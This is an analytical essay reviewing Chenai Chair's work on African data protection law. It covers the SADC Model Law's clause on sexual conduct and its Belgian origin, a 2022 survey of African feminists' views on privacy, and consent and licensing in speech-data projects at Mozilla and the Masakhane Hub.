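Chair named five SADC states that criminalised certain sex acts in ways designed to suppress particular groups: Namibia, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Her list omitted Zambia and Comoros, where same-sex acts were also crimes, and Mauritius, whose Supreme Court struck down the ban in October 2023. Namibia's High Court struck down its ban in June 2024, but the government appealed. The same month, a Malawian court upheld Malawi's ban. After these rulings, six states still had bans in force (Comoros, Eswatini,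 Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe), and Namibia will be a seventh if the appeal succeeds. The clause could do harm in more countries than these, because many that allow same-sex relationships still punish sex work.

### A Belgian clause and its Zimbabwean copy

Chair attributes the clause's wording to consultations and negotiations among regional stakeholders. But nearly the same clause appears in Article 6 of a Belgian statute, the *Act of 8 December 1992 on the protection of privacy*, which suggests otherwise. Vandendriessche and Mason (2016) translate the act as largely rewritten by a 1998 law, so the clause may date from after 1992.

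| | Belgium | SADC Model Law | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those whose "sexual behaviour can be qualified as an offence" | Those whose "sexual conduct can be qualified as an offence" | Those "of such sexual conduct" |
| Official backing | A public authority approves and subsidises the organisation | A public body recognises and subsidises it | A public body recognises it as responsible for these people's welfare |
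| Who authorises the processing | The King, by a decree that the Council of Ministers has discussed, after the privacy commission's advice | The competent public body, after the data protection authority's opinion | The same as in the Model Law |

Other passages also point to Belgium. The ITU draft refers to duties under "an act, decree or ordinance", and Vandendriessche and Mason explain that decrees and ordinances in this sense are the laws of Belgium's communities and regions. They also note that Belgium required written consent for sensitive data, while the EU's 1995 directive required only explicit consent. The Model Law also requires written consent. The draft's cover is dated March 2011 but its copyright line is dated 2012, so it is unclear whether the clause was there before the Gaborone workshop. The delegates may have approved the sentence, but they probably did not write it.

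This supports Chair's case against imported law, although the Model Law's drafters seem to have copied Belgium's addition to the European rules rather than the rules themselves. Louveaux (1999) wrote that Belgium's reform reproduced the EU directive nearly word for word, but the directive has no clause of this kind. Belgian law still has a similar exemption, according to activeMind.legal. Sex between consenting adults of the same sex is legal in Belgium, so the clause there covers a much narrower group, such as people who have abused children. In Malawi or Zambia, the same words would also cover gay men. The region's version also drops a safeguard, the need for a decision by the whole cabinet, so one public body can both fund an organisation and authorise its files.

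Zimbabwe's Parliament adopted the clause in section 11(6) of the 2021 Act but removed the reference to offences. The remaining text covers people "of such sexual conduct", although nothing earlier in the section describes any conduct. Officials could read this as applying to nobody or to anybody. POPIA has no equivalent clause.

Another change in Zimbabwe's Act may matter more. The ITU draft allows sensitive data to be processed without consent where necessary to comply with social security laws. Zimbabwe's Act replaces "social security laws" with "national security laws". Security officials who rely on this exception do not need the special authorisation that a treatment organisation does, and the exception covers political opinions, religion and gender as well as sex life. The change was made in Harare, which shows that local adaptation can make a foreign text more dangerous.

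### Gender as sensitive data

Chair credits the Model Law with recognising gender as sensitive data, but writes in her chapter on the 2020 study that the law does not fully engage with gender. The law's definition of sensitive data supports both statements, because it includes gender but the law never defines the word, and the entry covers data only when someone processes them for what they reveal or contain.

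The preamble to the ITU draft illustrates this condition with a photograph of a person in religious clothing, which is not sensitive if a website uses it only to show what the person looks like. By the same reasoning, the title "Ms" on a clinic's envelope would probably not be sensitive, but a list of women that a company compiled to target them would be. Chair also writes that the Model Law treats gender as binary. The definition does not settle this, though the "his/her" wording elsewhere gives her claim some support.

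The GDPR omits gender but lists sexual orientation, which the Model Law leaves out. Chair argues that omitting gender lets lawmakers overlook harms such as the stalking after contact tracing that she described in 2020. Her example does not really support a new category, because the stalker misused a telephone number and all these laws already forbid using contact-tracing data for a private purpose.

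Zimbabwe's Act shows how a category can be too broad. It covers any information that "reveals or contains" a person's gender, age, marital status or family status, without the Model Law's condition about the purpose of processing. Most first names reveal gender, so the Act, read literally, would require a shop to get written consent before saving most customers' names. Businesses are unlikely to follow such a rule, and a regulator that let them ignore it would find it harder to insist on written consent for dangerous records, such as a note that a patient is gay.

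### The remedies Chair proposes

Chair suggests starting with the Yogyakarta Principles, 29 principles on how human rights law applies to sexual orientation and gender identity. Experts from the UN, universities and other institutions developed them in 2006. Principle 6 covers privacy, and a 2017 supplement adds that anyone who requires information about a person's sex or gender must have a necessary and legitimate reason, and must respect that person's right to determine their own gender. This would do more for a non-binary patient than a longer list of sensitive data, because the clinic would have to justify asking for gender at all and then accept the patient's answer.

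The principles do not bind states, and governments that criminalise same-sex acts are the least likely to adopt them. Chair looks for African support in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also upholds self-determination. But the Charter grants that right to peoples, such as those under colonial rule, not to individuals describing their gender. It also has no express right to privacy. National constitutions offer a stronger legal basis, since most of those in the SADC region protect privacy, according to MISA.

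Many of Chair's other proposals draw on the work of the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. She wants governments to consult the public on legal terms that affect intersex, transgender and gender-diverse people. Data protection authorities would work out with gender-justice activists how to track the gender and sexuality issues raised in complaints, and organisations would check their systems for weaknesses and train their staff. She also repeats her call for awareness campaigns and impact assessments, and proposes a system for collecting evidence of how people experience the use of data about their gender and sexuality.

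None of this would remove section 15(4). Chair calls the clause alarming but does not ask SADC to delete it or to confine it to people convicted of sexual violence or abuse. SADC could do either in its current revision of the Model Law, and Namibia and Mozambique could leave the clause out of their bills. Her evidence system would be harder to set up because the region's regulators have little money. They could start more cheaply by recording which of the complaints they already receive concern gender or sexuality, and publishing the totals.

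## The 2022 study of African feminists and Chair's later work on language data

In her 2021 paper, Chair called for evidence of how people experience the use of their data. A year later she gathered some with Tinatswe Mhaka, a lawyer from Harare who founded Feminist Voices Zimbabwe. In *Where My Data At?* (2022), they asked how African feminists understand privacy, cope with datafication (the turning of everyday activity into data that others can track and analyse), and might resist it. They chose feminists because they expected them to recognise unequal power and to be central to any campaign that followed.

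### The panel, the survey and the diaries

The study began with an online discussion among four African feminists with expertise in data, privacy and gender. A month-long survey followed, with 64 respondents from 14 countries, including Britain and the United States. Most respondents were women, four were men and two were non-binary, and 56 per cent were aged 25 to 34.

Ten feminists from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe then took part in two weeks of exercises. In the first week, they kept a diary of a day online, searched the internet for traces of themselves and discussed the results on WhatsApp. In the second, they each tried a way to protect their data, then met on Zoom to agree on forms of resistance. Chair and Mhaka had wanted four people from each country so that they could compare the countries, but participants dropped out, and ten people were too few for a comparison.

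In the survey, 70 per cent said control over their information was a significant part of privacy. Some 48 per cent worried about how others use their information and 33 per cent about who can access it. Chair and Mhaka also asked whether respondents knew of four risks.

| Risk | Aware | Somewhat aware | Not aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gender-based violence that uses personal data, such as publishing someone's private details | 86% | 8% | 6% |
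| Dataveillance, or watching people through the data trails they leave | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| Bias in access, such as a voice system that fails on a feminine voice or an accent | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Discrimination in services, such as health care that depends on patient data | 56% | 30% | 14% |

Chair and Mhaka label these risks "concerns", but the answers measure awareness. The 86 per cent had heard of online violence, and the table doesn't show how many had suffered it. The respondents also chose to answer a survey about data rights, so the percentages can't be generalised to African women, or even to African feminists.

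Even in this sample of people interested in the subject, 44 per cent were not fully aware of discrimination in services, so awareness among the general public is probably lower still. The order of the risks makes sense, because a woman usually finds out when somebody publishes her address, but a clinic or lender seldom tells her that its software ranked her below other people.

### Data as part of the self, and consent by force

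Panellists and participants described data as closer to a part of themselves than to a possession. If data is part of a woman, she still has an interest in it after she hands it to a company, even for a fair price, as she would not with a car she had sold. This may be why so many respondents spoke of control.

They seldom felt that they had it. One participant described the terms of online services as "consent by force", because there was no real way to opt out. The report illustrates this through Nomalanga, an invented 30-year-old whose story combines all the participants' reflections. She uses WhatsApp to talk to her sister, send her lover an intimate picture with her face cropped out, discuss clients with colleagues, and deal with customers. She does not know whether discussing clients there is safe or ethical. Using a composite protects the participants' identities but hides how many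 of them had any one experience.

Unlike the social grant recipients in Chair's 2021 paper, who depended on a single state agency, Nomalanga could delete WhatsApp. But her family, employer and customers would still be using it, so she would lose contact and income if she refused the terms. Being able to message WhatsApp users from another app might change that, but better wording on the consent screen would not.

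The self-searches unsettled people more than the diaries did. Participants found articles that named them without their consent, and accounts whose passwords they had forgotten. Such traces can help an opponent find someone who campaigns for safe abortion or LGBTQI+ rights.

One participant had seen members of a chat group share a picture of an LGBTQIA person to stir up hatred. The participant concluded that it was safest to self-censor when nobody can tell where information will end up. Although this is a single account, it shows how misuse of one person's image can silence someone who was not pictured. A count of victims would not include that harm, and a law that lets only the person pictured complain would not address it.

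Chair and Mhaka also read the privacy policies of some services the participants used. The Zambia National Broadcasting Corporation's policy told European residents that they could see their information and have it corrected, updated or deleted, but did not make clear whether Zambians could do the same. Zambia's 2021 Data Protection Act gave Zambians rights that the policy could not cancel, but a Zambian viewer who read the policy would not have learned about them. The wording about European residents probably came from a template written for the GDPR. If so, it illustrates Chair's complaint about imported rules better than the examples she gave in 2021.

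### The call to action and what came of it

The report ends with a call to action on governance, movement building, and resistance. Under governance, African feminists would take part in decisions about data, design forms of data stewardship (in which a trusted body manages data on behalf of the people the data describes), and set up ways to document gendered harms and keep data holders accountable. Movement building would involve a network open to feminists working on any issue and an African Feminist Data Manifesto to give them a shared language. Resistance would include awareness campaigns for people with different levels of knowledge, and records of harm in local languages.

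Chair and Mhaka suggest connecting these issues to online gender-based violence, which people already know about and organise against. This is sensible campaigning, but it favours the risk that needs the least explanation. Fewer respondents knew about discrimination in services, where Chair found the largest legal gap.

The following year, Pollicy, a feminist technology collective, produced a manifesto of this kind. It brought together 25 activists, legal scholars, academics and human rights defenders in July 2023, and the *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) followed at a data festival in Nairobi. The manifesto supports full control over personal data, rejects surveillance as a tool of patriarchy, and calls on donors to provide flexible long-term funding. Puzzlingly, it calls for an end to "data sovereignty" but also urges governments to invest in data centres on the continent,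 which supporters of data sovereignty usually want.

The manifesto mentions neither Chair nor the 2022 report, so it would be wrong to credit it to them. But the two groups were close. Chair had co-written *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (2021), a study of how African feminist movements collect, share and use data, and according to Masakhane she now sits on Pollicy's board. Either group could have got the idea from the other.

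The closest thing to the accountability mechanism is a scorecard that rates data governance from an Afro-feminist standpoint. Pollicy's *Infosheet* (2025) describes plans to pilot it in three African countries, as part of a project that was to run until February 2026 and also train policymakers. The European Union and five of its member states fund the wider programme, and so help pay for an alternative to rules modelled on European ones.

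My Data Rights has remained a small source of knowledge rather than becoming a mass movement. TechCabal's *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn't just tech* reports that the initiative is also preparing new leaders to take over.

### Collecting speech at Mozilla

By 2022 Chair was also helping to collect data. Mozilla's *Announcing Partnership to Grow Kiswahili Data Set* introduced her as special advisor on Africa to Common Voice, which gathers speech recordings from volunteers. She later led its work on East African languages, according to her Mozilla profile, *Chenai Chair*.

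In the basic version of Common Voice, a volunteer reads a sentence aloud and other volunteers check that the recording matches the text. Developers use the matched pairs to train speech recognition software. Mozilla asked Kiswahili speakers for sentences under CC0, a legal tool for giving up rights in a work so that anyone may use it for any purpose, including profit. The Mozilla Foundation reported that after three months the Kiswahili project had two hours of speech from over 40 contributors.

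Few contributors to such projects are women. Rebecca Ryakitimbo, a Mozilla fellow in Tanzania, wrote a Gender Action Plan for the Kiswahili work with help from Chair and three others. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the plan identifies eight problems, including speech recognition that is less accurate for women and privacy concerns that affect how women use voice technology. It sets targets for recruiting contributors, collecting data, building models and choosing uses. At a planned "feminist write-a-thon", women would write sentences with feminist messages for volunteers to record.

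The project's legal terms fit less well with Chair's ideas. Common Voice publishes recordings under CC0 and lets contributors choose whether to give demographic details, according to git.law's summary of the privacy notice updated in December 2025. Volunteers cannot take back a CC0 release from people who already have the recording. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* adds that individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from AI models. A permanent release is nearly the opposite of the continuing process of consent that Chair argued for in 2021.

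SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that as companies used open datasets to build generative AI, the communities contributing to them also began to ask who benefited, and some wanted more transparency, control or payment. Mozilla responded with a new platform. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) says communities can set the terms on which others use their datasets, and can sell them. Common Voice stays under CC0, but since October 2025 developers have had to create an account on the new platform and accept its terms to download the recordings.

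Chair had left Mozilla by then, so these are the organisation's policies, not hers. They also give control to whoever uploads a dataset. If a language association uploads recordings by 200 women, it chooses the licence and the price, and the women have a say only if it gives them one.

### Terms at the Masakhane African Languages Hub

Chair now directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a community of African language researchers founded in 2019. The year before TechCabal profiled her as director, she advised developers on a podcast to build technology with communities and consider its effects on marginalised groups, according to iono.fm. As director, she can set the conditions under which others follow this advice.

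In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) writes that the Hub wants 500 hours of recorded speech in each of 50 languages. It largely pays other organisations to collect the data. In *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages*, Onyeagoro (2026) reports that in January the Hub asked for speech in 18 languages, with attention to gender balance, and for images, text and speech in 40. It also invited studies of how well AI models work in everyday African settings.

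In August the Hub named 26 recipients of a further round of grants, LINGUA Africa. One of them, HausaNLP, is building models that can distinguish between Hausa dialects, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026). Microsoft, a partner in the scheme, suggested up to $50,000 in cash and up to $50,000 in computing credits for projects that create data, and the money can go towards licensing.

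The Hub's rules on consent and ownership have developed more slowly than its data collection. Masakhane promises "ethical frameworks", and a job advertisement carried by AI4D calls the Hub's datasets open-source. But in April 2026, three months after the call for datasets went out, Chair wrote that the Hub was still establishing its guidance on licensing, attribution and safeguarding. Individual grant agreements may well contain strict conditions, but without common guidance a speaker's protection depends on which organisation records her.

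Another African speech project has made a firmer public commitment. Nanyang Technological University (2025) says every recording in it comes with informed consent, fair compensation and clear terms on data rights. The Hub's most specific promise of benefit is to users. Chair expects Project ECHO, which will support four AI tools for women's livelihoods and low-risk health needs, to benefit at least 20,000 women, though they may not be the women who supply the recordings.

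Chair is more wary when speaking for herself, and in *Linguistic Diversity*, Chair (2026) says companies have taken up African languages because they see new markets, and advises people to "follow the money". She warns that states and companies will be able to monitor people more easily once software understands their languages, and that some countries collect this data before their data protection laws are ready. Google's philanthropic arm and Microsoft help fund the Hub, so her advice applies to her own organisation. The Hub responds that Africans should build the tools as well as do the work, so that they are not just collecting data for others, and the 26 grants will be an early test of this approach.

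### Refusing collection and needing to be counted

In her 2022 report, Chair encourages women to resist data collection, but in her later language work she asks them to contribute more data. There are good reasons for both. Officials and developers can easily leave women out of budgets and services if they don't count them, and a company with no data on women cannot find out whether its system fails them.

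*Unlocking the Power in Gender Data* (Bobina, 2024), a Pollicy study that My Data Rights took part in and Chair reviewed, draws on twelve interviews and four focus groups in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia. A Ghanaian respondent had found few policies that required separate figures for women and men, and asked how anyone could then tell whether a programme had reached both. Bobina wants "gender data" to go beyond such figures and examine the norms and power relations that shape them. She also refers to the "paradox of exposure" from *Data Feminism*, the idea that the people who would gain most from being counted are often those whom counting puts in most danger.

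Bobina acknowledges that most respondents knew little about the subject and that the findings do not generalise. Her paper also uses a binary definition of gender, so the better statistics it calls for would still leave out non-binary people.

Developers need to know which recordings are by women to test whether speech recognition works as well for them as for men. They measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. Chair says 500 hours of speech can bring this rate close to 10 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that men speak 90 per cent of the words in a test and women 10 per cent, and that the error rate is 10 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. The overall rate is then 12 per cent, which is close to Chair's figure even though the rate for women is three times the rate for men.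 Common Voice lets speakers choose whether to give their gender, so a woman can withhold it for privacy, but her recordings then can't be used in the comparison.

In *Beneficial Visibility*, a study of South Africa's social grants written for the research group IT for Change, Razzano looks for a middle way. People and communities would decide how visible to be, and would reveal only what they must to receive a real benefit. She sets four conditions for this "beneficial visibility": an arrangement should serve individual and collective interests, let people give and withdraw permission, give them enough information to judge the risks and benefits, and, ideally, give them a say in what the system does. She suggests data trusts, in which trustees would negotiate on behalf of the people in a dataset.

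In South Africa, two in three recipients of a new pandemic relief grant were men, although two-thirds of those who lost jobs early in the crisis were women. Razzano attributes this mainly to a rule that barred people who already received another grant, such as child support. The state already knew about these women, so better data alone would not have helped them. Her account of facial recognition shows more clearly how a data system can exclude people. When the agency introduced it, the system could not easily identify people without a newer identity card, although their older document was still valid and they were entitled to the money.

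The right to withdraw is the weak point in Razzano's scheme. A grant recipient who withdraws her data may lose her grant, which brings back forced consent. A trust could still bargain over other uses of the data, such as marketing, and over how the agency treats people its software fails to recognise.

Chair's best reply is in her 2026 interview, where she says she wants people to take part voluntarily and projects to record a community's refusal clearly and accept it. Her targets suggest why this could work for language data, although she does not make the calculation herself. A thousand people who each record half an hour would supply 500 hours, so a project can recruit enough willing women to train and test a system without pressing anyone else. The reply does not apply to grants, because the state needs a record of every claimant. Limits on reuse like those the Constitutional Court imposed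 protect claimants better than a right to refuse.

Surveillance is harder to address. Once recordings from a thousand volunteers have been used to train a system to transcribe a language, the police can use it on the calls of everyone who speaks that language, including people who refused to be recorded. Only a decision by the whole community could prevent that, and community members disagree. Chair describes young people who want to record their language to feel closer to their families, and elders who refuse because they see the language as personal or want to protect the community.

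She also says that collectors need to speak to the chief or village headman who approves the data collection, and that patriarchal norms may keep women from taking part. A headman could commit women who have not agreed, or exclude women who want to contribute. Chair proposes involving state-recognised language councils and finding out how each community gives permission, but she says "I don't have the answer" on who owns a language. Collectors could at least ask women without the headman present before treating his approval as the community's consent.
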